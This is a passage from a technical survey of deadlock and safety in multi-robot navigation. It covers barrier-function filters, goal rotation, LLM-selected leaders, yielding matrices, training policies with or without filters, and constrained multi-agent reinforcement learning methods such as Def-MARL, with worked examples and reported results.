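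As $\zeta_i$ rises, the controller gradually replaces the robot's goal with one rotated about the map's origin. For example, a 20-degree rotation would move a goal at $(10, 0)$ to about $(9.4, 3.4)$. An auxiliary barrier condition keeps the pull towards the shifted goal from lining up with the push from a neighbour, which rules out the force balance behind the deadlock. The collision constraint stays unchanged in the optimisation, so the robot remains safe during the detour.

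Zhang and colleagues prove that the robots never deadlock if the pull and the push are not aligned at the start. Two robots that meet exactly head-on do not satisfy this starting condition. If the alignment occurs while the auxiliary condition is on, the optimisation may have no solution. The robot then stops and keeps turning its shifted goal at a small constant rate until the alignment ends. For a velocity-controlled robot, stopping always satisfies its share of the collision constraint.

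The proof has a weakness for large teams because it assumes that a low indicator means the robots are far apart, but the risk value is an average. Suppose two robots in a team of 12 have stalled face to face while the other ten stand 10 metres away. With the settings in the table, each stalled robot has a risk value of about 10 and an indicator of nearly zero, so its goal would not shift. The auxiliary condition has a related problem. The controller multiplies it by $\zeta_i$, but multiplying an inequality by a positive number does not change which actions satisfy it. In theory the condition therefore always applies, and Zhang and colleagues rely on numerical rounding to switch it off.

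The theorem rules out a standstill but does not prove that the robots will reach their goals. In a simulation of four robots swapping places, the ordinary controller stalled after about 70 steps. Reis and colleagues' method and the new one both brought the robots to their goals, and the new one was faster. Zhang and colleagues also simulated scenarios with up to 12 robots, running ten trials of each. After 500 steps, robots using the new method were closer to their goals on average than those using the older one. All these tests had symmetrical starting positions, so they did not include a small deadlock inside a widely spread team.

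Four real wheeled robots also swapped places around a fifth acting as a fixed obstacle, while a motion-capture system broadcast every robot's position. The method needs the positions and velocities of all the other robots, but not their goals. Each robot returns to its original goal as the indicator falls, but the method does not optimize the detours for the team as a whole.

### Appointing a leader

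Some teams stall because of an obstacle rather than a meeting between robots. *Large Language Models to the Rescue* (Garg, Arkin et al., 2024) studies teams whose robots have to stay within communication range of one another. If the robots at the two ends of a chain try to pass an obstacle on opposite sides, the chain cannot stretch further and the whole team stops. The robots run a version of the GCBF+ policy that is also trained to maintain communication links. When they stall, a language model selects whom they should follow.

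The language model intervenes when the robots' average speed falls below 0.2 and their average distance from their goals exceeds 0.4. The robots can compute these averages by exchanging values with their neighbours. But a team average can miss a single stuck robot. If four of five robots have arrived and the fifth is stuck 1.5 units from its goal, the average distance is only 0.3, so the model does not intervene. The test can also trigger too early, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that some of the deadlocks it detects might have ended without help.

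The language model receives a text description of the robots' positions and goals, the links between them and the obstacles they can see. It chooses a leader and a direction (left, right or towards the goal). The robot nearest to the leader follows it. Then, of the remaining robots, the one nearest to any robot in the formation follows that robot, and so on until all the robots have joined. Each follower's temporary goal is the position of the robot ahead of it, unless the follower is already close to its original goal. The formation lasts for 20 steps, after which the robots resume their original goals.

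Garg and colleagues tested teams of five robots in 20 randomised rooms designed to trap the low-level policy. Without a planner, no team got all five robots to their goals. A hand-written rule, which chose the leader by its distance from the goal and by how fast the team would move behind it, got all five there in three rooms. The language model GPT-3.5 did better than the rule, and best when the prompt contained no worked examples.

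The planners did worse with larger teams. In randomly generated surroundings, the researchers also asked the model the same question ten times and used the most common answer. With five robots this was the best method, and in most cases the whole team arrived. With ten robots it failed almost completely, and the most common answer was only slightly more common than the others, perhaps because there were more possible leaders. With 15 robots, most planners failed in almost every case. These results come from an early language model, so they are poor evidence of what current models could do.

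*Foundation Models to the Rescue*, the expanded version of the paper, extends the tests to mazes with 25 and 50 robots and adds vision-language models, which receive an image of the scene. The planner now gives the leader a list of waypoints instead of a direction. In teams of ten or more, the robots form clusters, and each cluster follows its own sub-leader. Far fewer robots reached their goals when they all followed a single leader.

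They also compared the models with simpler planners. In the five-robot rooms, teams with randomly chosen leaders travelled the farthest, and fewer of them arrived than with some of the models. A planner that used A*, a standard algorithm for finding short paths, led to the longest journeys in the 25-robot maze.

A poor answer from the language model cannot directly cause a collision, because the low-level policy still chooses every movement. Safety during the manoeuvre therefore depends on that policy, which is learned and did not prevent every collision in the crowded GCBF+ tests.

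The team can fall back into the same deadlock once the original goals return. Garg and colleagues treat the number of interventions as a rough measure of quality, since a good intervention should not need repeating. In the expanded paper, they argue that a deadlock cannot last, because the planner steps in whenever the team is slow and at least one robot always has free space to move into. They assume that a formula picks the leader, and they show only that some robot will move. The team could still stall, follow a leader away and return to the same place indefinitely, which would be a livelock.

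### A matrix of who gives way

A central controller can decide the order in which robots cross before any of them stops. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) studies robots that drive along fixed, straight corridors that share a crossing. The robots cannot turn or reverse, so only their crossing order needs to be decided. At most one robot at a time may be inside a circle around the crossing. The radius is a safety margin plus the shortest stopping distance among the robots at that moment.

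The controller collects the state of every robot and chooses all the accelerations together. As in an ordinary barrier filter, it penalises departures from the nominal accelerations. It also adds a cost that depends on a yielding matrix, a table in which the number $q_{ij}$ expresses how strongly robot $i$ should go ahead of robot $j$. With two robots, whose accelerations are $u_1$ and $u_2$, the part of this cost that affects the choice is

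$$\sigma\,u_1u_2 - b\,\Delta\,(u_1-u_2),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sum of $q_{12}$ and $q_{21}$, $\Delta$ is $q_{12}$ minus $q_{21}$, and $b$ is the strongest braking, written as a positive number. If $q_{12}$ is larger than $q_{21}$, the second term makes it cheaper for robot 1 to accelerate more than robot 2.

The main simulations use a weight of 0.9 for following the nominal control and 0.1 for yielding, with $q_{12} = 2$, $q_{21} = 1$ and maximum braking of 3.4 metres per second squared. When both robots are at the desired speed and no safety constraint is active, the optimal controls speed robot 1 up by 0.23 metres per second squared and slow robot 2 down by the same amount, so the robots begin to separate long before they reach the crossing. Giving more weight to one robot's departures from the nominal control in an ordinary barrier filter would not have this effect, because such a filter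 leaves the nominal control unchanged until a constraint becomes active.

#### Why these robots cannot all stop

Rostomyan and colleagues prove that deadlock is impossible if every nominal controller proposes a positive acceleration when all the robots are at rest and the matrix gives at least one robot priority over each of the others. A robot's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, so a small acceleration from rest has no immediate effect on that distance. The barrier condition therefore places no limit on the accelerations of robots at rest, whereas in the head-on standstill it cancels the nominal velocity. The other two parts of the cost then give the priority robot a positive acceleration unless another robot is already starting to move.

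The proof uses a definition of deadlock that covers only a standstill in which no robot has yet cleared the crossing. With three or more robots, it therefore does not rule out the first getting through and the rest stalling behind it. It also gives no upper bound on how long the robots take to cross.

#### A larger margin to make up for relaxed constraints

The accelerations have limits, so the barrier condition is sometimes impossible to meet. To ensure that the optimisation always has a solution, the controller may relax the condition by an amount $\delta$, at a cost. That would normally remove the safety guarantee. Rostomyan and colleagues restore it by making the circle larger than it needs to be. If $\delta_m$ is the largest relaxation that can occur, $\gamma$ plays the role of $\alpha$ in the barrier condition, and $\tilde d$ is the margin the designer really wants, the controller must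 use a margin $d_0$ with

$$d_0^2 \ge \tilde d^2 + \frac{\delta_m}{\gamma}.$$

For robots with a radius of 1 metre in corridors that cross at right angles, $\tilde d$ must exceed 1.41 metres. The simulations use a $d_0$ of 4 metres, so robots wait much farther from the crossing than their size requires. A higher penalty on relaxation cannot remove all of this extra distance, because the braking limit causes some of the relaxation.

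#### What happens when a robot fails

The simulations cover two robots, although the theory allows more. Both start at rest 30 metres from the crossing. Robot 1 goes first when $q_{12}$ is the larger of the two numbers, and swapping them reverses the order. Giving the yielding cost more weight made the robots cross farther apart in time and the second one take longer. Each decision took 1.4 milliseconds to compute.

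In the failure test, robot 1 had priority but broke down 10 metres from the crossing and braked as hard as it could. From 3 metres per second it would stop within 1.3 metres, well outside the circle. Robot 2 had begun to give way but then crossed first. A rigid rule that robot 1 always goes first would have left robot 2 waiting. If robot 1 fails inside the circle, robot 2 stops safely at the edge but has to wait for someone to remove the broken robot.

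The yielding matrix lets a designer favour an urgent robot, which the rotation procedure does not allow. However, the controller accounts only for the accelerations at each instant, not the team's total delay. If the designer gives priority to the wrong robot, the team will cross safely but in an order that causes unnecessary delay.

### Making indecision unstable

Robots may also be able to settle their order without a central controller. In *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments*, Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard (2026) argue that a controller should make collective indecision unstable, so that the robots leave it by themselves, rather than treat deadlocks as something to detect and repair. They note that earlier studies of barrier functions also linked deadlock-free motion to instability, but only for small groups and with central information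 or joint optimisation.

In their method, each robot keeps to its planned path and changes only its speed. It measures its neighbours' relative positions and velocities, and projects its own path and theirs forward in straight lines. If the robot and a neighbour would be near the crossing point at the same time, the one that would arrive first tends to speed up and the other to slow down. This widens the gap between their arrival times, which strengthens both tendencies. When a conflict becomes urgent, this feedback outweighs the damping that normally returns the robots to their planned speeds, and even a tiny difference in arrival times grows until it is clear which robot goes first.

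Suppose two paths cross at right angles, the minimum distance is 1 metre and both robots travel at 1 metre per second. Robot A is 3 metres from the crossing point and robot B is 3.2 metres away. A would be within 1 metre of the crossing point from 2 to 4 seconds from now, and B from 2.2 to 4.2 seconds. If A speeds up to 1.3 metres per second and B slows to 0.7, A leaves this zone after 3.08 seconds and B enters it after 3.14, so their times no longer overlap. Both robots then return to their planned speeds.

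Sinhmar and colleagues prove that any finite number of such robots will avoid collisions, deadlock and livelock, and will settle on an order within a finite time. The robots do not have to communicate or know one another's goals. The proof requires a sufficient sensing range, fast enough responses and enough room to change speed. The researchers also tested the method in large simulations and on real robots.

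Two robots that meet head-on along the same line cannot get past each other by changing speed, so the method uses a path planner to find a new route for at least one of them.

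## Training the policy together with its shield

A designer who can retrain the policies can also keep the shield on during training. When two robots meet head-on, a policy that proposes driving straight ahead then earns nothing, because the shield stops the robot. A proposal that includes some sideways motion takes the robot past the other one and earns the reward for arriving. Training can in principle find this difference by trial and error, and the resulting policy suits the shielded robot.

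### How much the policy gains

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested training with a safety filter on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight slightly larger than its permitted area. The highest possible return was 250. Policies trained without a filter scored 222.1 when run without one and 200.2 when run with a predictive filter. Policies trained with the filter scored up to 214.1 when run with it.

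Most of this gain did not require the filter during training. Policies trained without it, but with a penalty for breaking the limits, scored up to 210.3 when the researchers attached the filter afterwards. On a real drone, where the maximum was 375, the corresponding scores were 263.5 for ordinary training, 311.7 for training with the penalty and 316.1 for training behind the filter. The filter made a much larger difference to safety during training, cutting the share of simulated training steps that broke a limit from at least 67 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

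Policies adapt to the filter. *FAITH* (2026) learns both the filter and the policy, and its task return fell when the researchers stopped training the policy through the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* describes policies that learn to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides.

But training behind the filter is not always the best choice. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, studied two simulated walking and running robots with a speed limit. They adjusted each filter until test runs showed that the risk of an unsafe episode was acceptably low. Adding the filter to policies trained without regard to the limit cut their average return from 7,267 to 543. Policies trained behind the filter averaged about 1,100, while those trained with a penalty for speeding and filtered afterwards averaged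 2,337.

Training can also target the standstill points of a barrier filter directly. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, tune the nominal controller, the filter's weights and $\alpha$ together. They simulate the filtered machine from many starting points and adjust the settings to reduce its distance from the goal, along the way and at the end. In simulations with obstacles, this removed stable, unwanted standstill points. The method covers a single machine with linear dynamics, and an unstable standstill point remains behind an isolated obstacle.

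### Many proposals, one executed action

The filter also hides information from the learner. Suppose $u^b$ is an action on the edge of the safe set of actions, and $n$ is a direction pointing straight out of that set. A least-change filter $\Phi$ then gives

$$\Phi(u^b + \zeta n) = u^b \quad\text{for every } \zeta > 0.$$

All these proposals lead to the same next state and reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing.

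In the head-on example, the filter caps each robot's speed at 0.375 metres per second when the robots are 2 metres apart. Suppose the robots choose a speed once a second and both propose the same one. Each earns a reward equal to the distance it covers in that second, minus 10 if the robots end up closer than the minimum distance of 1 metre.

| Proposed speed (m/s) | Executed speed (m/s) | Reward with the filter | Reward without the filter |
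|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.375 | −9.4 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | −9 |

With the filter on, proposing 1 is as good as proposing 0.375. The learner's estimate is correct for the filtered robot but far too high for an unfiltered one.

Aliasing can also slow learning while the filter stays on. Many algorithms train a critic, which estimates the long-run reward of each action, and shift the policy in the direction that raises this estimate. Above 0.375 the estimate is flat, so it gives no direction in which to shift a policy that proposes 1.

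When two robots are stopped head-on, aliasing affects only the forward part of the velocity, so they can still learn from sideways proposals. Three robots stalled in a triangle have less to learn from, because the filter cancels every proposal within 30 degrees of the direction to the centre. A policy whose proposals all fall in that range can discover a way out only through a large random deviation.

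The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Markgraf and colleagues tested four single-agent tasks and found no convergence problems when they treated the filter as part of the environment. They explain that a critic always has some error, which can create a slope where the true value is flat. Aliasing caused more problems when they built the filter into the policy and calculated how changes in the proposal affect the executed action. That calculation always gives zero in the direction of the correction, and several runs failed to converge.

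Kushwaha and Biron found a more serious failure when they trained a simulated cart to balance a pole. Four of ten runs never learned the task, although the filter was part of the environment. In one of these runs, the filter mapped 55 per cent of the action range to a single action, and the critic's estimate varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a healthy run.

### Learning from the executed action

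One common fix is to record the action the machine executed instead of the one the policy proposed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic this way because the executed action caused the result.

This creates a new problem if the policy still relies on the critic to evaluate its proposals. Whenever the filter intervenes, the critic has never been trained on the proposed action, so its estimate is unreliable. Kushwaha and Biron found that a critic trained on executed actions did as well as one trained on proposals in seven of eight tasks. In the eighth, one of five runs failed to learn. Using executed actions also made training about six times slower, because the filter had to correct every future action that the critic evaluated.

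A consistent method can estimate the value of proposed actions and treat the filter as part of the environment, as in the theorem by Oh and colleagues on perfect filters. Or it can learn from executed actions and evaluate the critic only on those actions.

### Penalising each correction

The other common repair subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the filter changes an action:

$$r' = r - w\,\|u - \Phi(u)\|^2.$$

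Here $r$ is the original reward, $u$ is the proposed action, $\Phi(u)$ is the executed one and $w$ is a weight. In the head-on example, a weight of 1 reduces the reward for proposing 0.6 metres per second to 0.32, and the reward for proposing 1 metre per second to −0.02. A proposal of 0.375 keeps its full reward and becomes the best choice. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar penalty, without the square.

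With a penalty weight of 0.3, all four of Kushwaha and Biron's runs that had failed learned the task. With a weight of 1, one of them recovered only partially. Markgraf and colleagues also found that large weights could greatly reduce performance on one of their tasks, and they point out that the penalty changes the goal of the optimisation.

In teams, the penalty can encourage agents to stop trying to move. Suppose two robots are face to face at the minimum distance, each proposing 1 metre per second. The filter cancels both proposals, and each robot receives a penalty of $w$ at every step. A robot that proposes zero makes just as much progress without the penalty. If both robots learn to propose zero, they no longer count as deadlocked under Grover and colleagues' test, which requires a nonzero nominal action, but they are just as stuck. In a milder example, Choi and colleagues' drones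 kept apart but reached fewer waypoints when they were penalised for every correction.

The penalty also affects how much a policy depends on its filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested the same policies with the filter on and off:

| Penalty weight | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

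The policies that performed best with the filter were almost useless without it. Policies trained with heavier penalties kept their return when the filter was removed, but still broke the limits in some places. The researchers therefore advise against removing the filter, even after training with a penalty.

### Copying the filter into the policy

If the filter is removed after training, a team doesn't have to run a joint filter, which needs more computation as the team grows. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) trains a single robot behind a barrier filter, adds a reward for meeting the barrier condition, and then runs the policy without the filter. Yang, Werner and colleagues tested this on navigation tasks and a humanoid robot.

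Gadipudi and colleagues use a different method for teams, in which a joint barrier filter corrects all the agents' actions during training and the learner uses only the executed actions. Their algorithm, implicit Q-learning, evaluates the critic only on actions in the recorded data. It trains the policy to copy the executed actions, weighting each in proportion to $e^{3A}$, where $A$ is the amount by which the action's estimated value exceeds the usual value of that state. An action whose $A$ is 0.5 higher than another's counts about 4.5 times as much. Actions that the filter corrected get extra weight.

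The filter keeps the agents out of dangerous situations, so the recorded data don't cover them. A policy running without the filter may enter such situations without having been trained for them. Gadipudi and colleagues fill this gap by distillation, training one controller to reproduce the outputs of another. At every update, they use 256 states. Some come from the recorded data, some are randomly altered copies of those, and 40 per cent place agents close to an obstacle, a wall or one another and heading towards it. A simple reference controller proposes an action in each state, the joint filter corrects it, and the policy learns to output the corrected action. No agent carries out these actions, so this part of the training cannot cause collisions.

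The reference controller matters for deadlock. If it only drove towards the goal, the policy would copy the filter's standstill in a head-on meeting, as a GCBF+ policy can. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore add a sideways component to the direction $\hat g$ of the goal:

$$w = \hat g + \sum_k \max(0,\,1-\Delta_k)\,\max(0,\,-\hat g\cdot n_k)\;t(n_k).$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the clearance in metres to neighbour or obstacle $k$, $n_k$ points from that object to the agent, and $t(n_k)$ is $n_k$ rotated 90 degrees clockwise. The term is zero when the clearance exceeds 1 metre and largest when the object is straight ahead. When two agents meet head-on, each steers to its own left, by 27 degrees at a clearance of half a metre and 45 degrees at zero clearance, so they go round each other. In the triangle, the rule turns each agent by about 50 degrees, which is outside the range that the filter cancels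 completely.

After training, each agent runs the policy without a filter and uses only what it senses within about 3 metres. It does not communicate with the other agents or have any information about their proposals.

### Collisions and goals reached without the filter

Gadipudi and colleagues tested their policies in a simulated arena 10 metres square. The agents started on a circle with their goals on the opposite side, so they all had to cross the middle, where the obstacles were. The table compares their local-sensing policies with a team version of CBF-RL. It shows the percentage of episodes with collisions and the percentage of agents that reached their goals, with 300 episodes per entry.

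| Agents, obstacles | Control | Collisions, new method | Goals, new method | Collisions, CBF-RL | Goals, CBF-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 | Velocity | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99.3 |
| 3, 2 | Velocity | 0 | 100 | 5.7 | 37.7 |
| 3, 4 | Velocity | 0 | 95.4 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| 1, 4 | Acceleration | 0 | 100 | 2.7 | 99.0 |
| 3, 2 | Acceleration | 0 | 100 | 22.7 | 99.3 |
| 3, 4 | Acceleration | 0 | 93.4 | 44.0 | 11.4 |

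The new method had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. To find out why, the researchers removed parts of it in the hardest setting, with three acceleration-controlled agents and four obstacles. They also tested the same policies, without retraining, on teams of 16 with two obstacles. The last two rows show soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that learns the value of the proposed actions.

| Training method | Collisions, 3 agents | Goals, 3 agents | Collisions, 16 agents | Goals, 16 agents |
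|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0 | 93.4 | 7.0 | 99.6 |
| Full method, one fifth of the weight on copying | 0 | 97.9 | 36.0 | 99.7 |
| Copying the filter only | 0 | 93.2 | 2.0 | 92.6 |
| Learning from executed actions only | 8.0 | 99.9 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Soft actor-critic and copying | 0 | 95.4 | 13.0 | 99.6 |
| Soft actor-critic only | 98.3 | 100 | 100 | 99.7 |

After the filter was removed, the ordinary learner collided in 98.3 per cent of episodes, as action aliasing would predict. Learning only from executed actions reduced this to 8 per cent, and copying the filter eliminated collisions in the three-agent scenes with either algorithm. Copying evidently provides most of the safety, though learning from executed actions roughly halved the collisions in the larger team. The unsafe policies' high goal rates should be interpreted carefully, because agents in these simulations can collide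 and still reach their goals.

Policies with a view of the whole arena collided in 7 to 8 per cent of the hardest episodes. The researchers conclude that local sensing is safer, but the whole-arena policies also used a different type of neural network. The local-sensing network had no collisions even with an unlimited range.

### Whether the missing agents were at a standstill

About 5 to 7 per cent of the new method's agents failed to reach their goals in the hardest scenes. Gadipudi and colleagues write that the local policy "waits" where two obstacles leave a narrow gap, which suggests a standstill. But they did not count deadlocks or record how many of the failed agents were still moving when time ran out.

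They also call the shortfall a ceiling set by the scenes, since only 95 per cent of agents reached their goals even with the filter. That ceiling does not appear to be strict, because 97.9 per cent arrived, still without collisions, when training put less weight on copying. At least part of the shortfall therefore seems to come from imitating the filtered reference controller too closely, but loosening the imitation led to many more collisions in the larger team.

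Only 0 to 13 per cent of CBF-RL's agents reached their goals in these scenes even with the filter on, so removing the filter did not cause its low goal rates. Gadipudi and colleagues blame its reward, which penalises approaching any obstacle or agent, because every route through a crowded crossing comes close to something. With velocity control, about 95 per cent of episodes had no collision, but no agent reached its goal. The paper does not establish whether those agents stood still or kept moving. These results do not test the method at its best, because Yang and colleagues designed it for single robots and the team version's reward weight came from a brief search over three values.

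### What a learned copy gives up

A learned copy lacks the filter's guarantee because it can make mistakes, and its safety depends on how large they are. For velocity-controlled agents, Gadipudi and colleagues measure the amount by which an action breaks the barrier condition,

$$\nu = \max(0,\,-\dot h-\alpha h),$$

and prove that if $\nu$ never exceeds some value $\bar\nu$, then $h$ never falls below $-\bar\nu/\alpha$. The errors do not accumulate, because the further $h$ falls below zero, the faster the barrier condition requires it to rise.

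The filter keeps agents slightly farther apart than they need to be to avoid contact, so it can tolerate small errors. With $\alpha$ at 3 per second and an extra margin of 0.2 metres between agents, they cannot collide with each other as long as the error $\nu$ stays below 0.6 metres per second. A steady error of 0.3 metres per second would use up at most half of the margin. The margin around obstacles is only 0.075 metres, so the limit there is 0.225 metres per second.

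Training reduces the average error over the states the researchers created, but it does not ensure that the error always stays below these limits. The average bounds the collision probability only if those states represent the ones the agents will meet. Even then the bound is loose, reaching about 4 per cent per time step for each obstacle in the reported figures for one velocity-controlled policy. Over an episode of 1,000 steps this adds up to more than 100 per cent, which places no useful limit on collisions. The low collision rates in the tests are much stronger evidence of safety. For acceleration-controlled agents, including the drones in the flight tests, the theoretical error from using discrete time steps can take up most of the margin, so the researchers rely on measurements.

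Some of the error is unavoidable because each agent has less information than the joint filter. Suppose two agents are at the minimum distance and agent B proposes 0.5 metres per second. The joint filter moves B backwards at 0.25 if agent A proposes 1, and forwards at 0.25 if A proposes zero. If B cannot tell which A will propose and both are equally likely, the best imitation is to stand still. This is safe, but it does not reproduce the filter's decision about who gives way. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) deals with a similar gap when it copies a filter that has full information into one that has only a camera image.

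The copy also becomes less reliable as conditions differ more from those in training. Policies trained with three agents had no collisions in teams of up to eight, but in teams of 20 with random starting positions, 3.3 per cent of episodes had a collision. Gadipudi and colleagues also flew three or five real drones without a filter, using motion capture to track their positions. In 17 of 18 flights, all the drones arrived without touching. In the remaining flight, two drones met in a narrow opening and touched because the policy steered them together. A working barrier filter would have kept them apart, but they might have got stuck there.

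Repeated testing can provide a guarantee without a filter, but only for a fixed policy in the conditions tested. A controller passes Kushwaha and Biron's test if at most 8 of 300 new episodes are unsafe, which shows with 95 per cent confidence that its risk of an unsafe episode is below 5 per cent. Of 120 single-machine policies trained without a filter, 78 passed a test of this kind as they were, and 114 passed with a filter added. Gadipudi and colleagues recorded no collisions in their 600 hardest local-sensing episodes, which by the same reasoning indicates an average collision rate below about 0.5 per cent for those policies in those scenes.

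## Making safety part of the objective instead of filtering

The policies that Gadipudi and colleagues run without a filter still learn from one. A designer can also omit the filter entirely and search for the policy with the lowest team cost among those that never enter an unsafe state. Zhang and colleagues do this with Def-MARL (distributed epigraph form multi-agent reinforcement learning), presented in the 2025 paper that contains the criticism of shields.

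A learning algorithm starts without information about which policies are safe. It must optimize a single number that reflects both cost and safety.

### Penalties also change what the team learns

The simplest way to combine the two is to add a penalty to the cost. Let $h$ be a safety margin, such as the distance between the two closest agents minus the minimum distance, so that $h$ is negative when the agents are too close. The penalised cost of a step is

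$$l' = l + \beta\,\max(0, -h),$$

where $l$ is the original cost and $\beta$ is a weight that the designer chooses.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulated task with three agents on one side of a corridor and three goals on the other. The corridor is too narrow for two agents side by side. The cost depends on the distance from each goal to the nearest agent, so it doesn't matter which agent covers which goal. With a light penalty ($\beta = 0.02$), the team left one agent behind. With a heavy one ($\beta = 0.5$), the agents ignored the goals and only kept themselves safe.

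The second result is a little surprising, because a plan that never breaks the rule incurs no penalty, however heavy, so the best safe plan should still beat standing still. The failures probably occur because learning algorithms explore by acting partly at random, and an agent doing this in a narrow corridor will sometimes hit something. The paper attributes the failures only partly to the changed objective.

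In the crossing example from earlier, suppose each run lasts ten steps and a collision does not stop the robots. If both go at the same time, they collide and the team loses 4 points. If they take turns, it loses 5 points, but random exploration still causes a collision in 10 per cent of runs. If neither sets off, it loses 20 points. With a further penalty of $w$ points per collision, the average losses are $4+w$, $5+0.1w$ and 20. The team does best by colliding if $w$ is below about 1.1, by taking turns if it is between 1.1 and 150, and by never setting off if it is above 150. If exploration causes a collision in half of the runs in which they take turns, taking turns is best only when $w$ is between 2 and 30.

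### Why a multiplier only grows

Instead of choosing the weight by hand, a designer can let the algorithm adjust it. This is the Lagrangian method, and the weight is called a multiplier, $\lambda$. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ when the agents break the rule more than the designer allows and lowers it when they break it less. If the designer allows no violation at all, the update becomes

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta \sum_k \max(0, -h(x^k)),$$

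where $\eta$ is a step size. The sum is never negative, so $\lambda$ can rise or stay where it is, but it can't fall.

Suppose that at the crossing $\eta$ is 1, each collision counts as 1 and the multiplier $\lambda$ starts at zero. After two updates, $\lambda$ is high enough to make the robots take turns. It then rises by 0.1 per update on average, because exploration still causes some collisions, and passes 150 after about 1,500 updates. If the robots are still exploring as much by then, they stop setting off, and nothing brings $\lambda$ down. A large $\lambda$ also makes the policy change more after every violation, which makes training unstable.

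The standard multi-agent version of the method, MAPPO-Lagrangian, avoids this in practice by hardly adjusting the multiplier. Zhang and colleagues found that its official code uses a step size of $10^{-7}$, so the starting value largely determines the result and the method behaves much like a fixed penalty. In the corridor, a starting value of 1 left an agent behind and a starting value of 5 made the team ignore the goals. When they raised the step size to 0.003, training became unstable. They also tried counting only the worst violation in each run instead of summing all violations, but the multiplier kept rising.

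*SafeDiSTL* (2026) reports more recent figures for a transport task in which the agents share a safety constraint. Its version of MAPPO-Lagrangian periodically resets the multipliers, so unlimited multiplier growth cannot explain the results.

| Obstacles | Method | Reached the goal | Kept the constraint | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No multiplier | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| 1 | Multiplier | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
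| 2 | No multiplier | 38.6% | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | Multiplier | 26.6% | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| 3 | No multiplier | 17.9% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| 3 | Multiplier | 17.1% | 21.2% | 2.2% |

The multiplier made the agents safer in every setting, but mostly in runs where they did not reach the goal.

### A limit on the cost instead of a weight on safety

Def-MARL uses the epigraph form, a standard way of rewriting an optimisation problem. It introduces a number $z$ as an upper limit on the team's cost, and then looks for the lowest limit that a safe policy can meet. If $J(\pi)$ is the total cost of policy $\pi$ and $H(\pi)$ is the smallest safety margin at any point in the run, the problem is

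$$\min_z\ z \quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_\pi\ \max\{-H(\pi),\ J(\pi)-z\} \le 0.$$

The expression in braces contains two shortfalls. The first is positive if the team breaks the safety rule, and the second if it exceeds the cost limit. For a given $z$, the inner problem is to find the policy that minimises the larger shortfall. The outer problem is to find the smallest $z$ for which neither shortfall is positive.

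For example, suppose robot A must stay at least 1 metre from an obstacle as it passes, and the team's cost is $5 + 2c$ if the clearance is $c$ metres, because a wider detour takes longer. The shortfalls are $1-c$ and $5+2c-z$. As $c$ grows, the first falls and the second rises, so the best compromise is where they are equal.

| Cost limit $z$ | Best clearance (m) | Team cost | Both shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|
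| 6.4 | 0.8 | 6.6 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 7.6 | 1.2 | 7.4 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 | −1 |

With a limit of 6.4, the robot passes too close and its cost still exceeds the limit. The smallest limit that a safe policy can meet is 7, and the policy for that limit has the lowest cost of any safe policy. Finding it does not require deciding how many units of cost a metre of clearance is worth. The method also subtracts $z$ from the cost instead of multiplying anything by it, so a large $z$ does not make the policy updates larger, as a large multiplier does.

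Two robots that stay face to face at the minimum distance satisfy every constraint of a barrier filter. In this form, they keep adding to the team's cost and eventually exceed any finite limit $z$. This protects against deadlock only if the limit is tight, however. When $z$ is very large, only the safety margin matters, and the best policy is to keep far away from everything.

Son, Jung and colleagues have since used the same form for a different conflict. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026), agents receive extra reward for exploring, which can distract them from the team's task if the designer adds it to the task reward. Their method instead maximises exploration on condition that task performance does not drop, and they report better results than strong existing methods on three sets of cooperative tasks. This supports the claim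 that the form can replace a hand-tuned weight, though their constraint applies to performance over a whole run, not safety at every step.

### How Def-MARL trains and runs

The best policy depends on $z$, so Zhang and colleagues train one neural network that takes $z$ as an input along with each agent's observations. Training solves the inner problem for many values of $z$ at once:

1. Pick random starting positions and a random $z$.
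2. Run the current policy, and after each step subtract that step's cost from $z$. The number that remains is the budget for the rest of the run.
3. Train one network to estimate the team's future cost from the state of the whole team, and another to estimate each agent's smallest future margin from that agent's own observations.
4. Adjust the policy to reduce whichever of the two estimated shortfalls is larger, and repeat.

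At the crossing, the safe plan costs 2, 2 and 1 in successive steps. A budget of 5 therefore falls to 3, then 1, then 0, and at every step it exactly covers the remaining cost. The policy doesn't need to remember past costs because the remaining budget already accounts for them.

The agents solve the outer problem while they are operating. At each step, agent $i$ searches for $z_i$, the smallest $z$ for which the network predicts that the agent will stay safe. This is a search over a single number, which standard root-finding methods do quickly. The agents then exchange their answers, and all of them use the largest:

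$$z = \max_i z_i.$$

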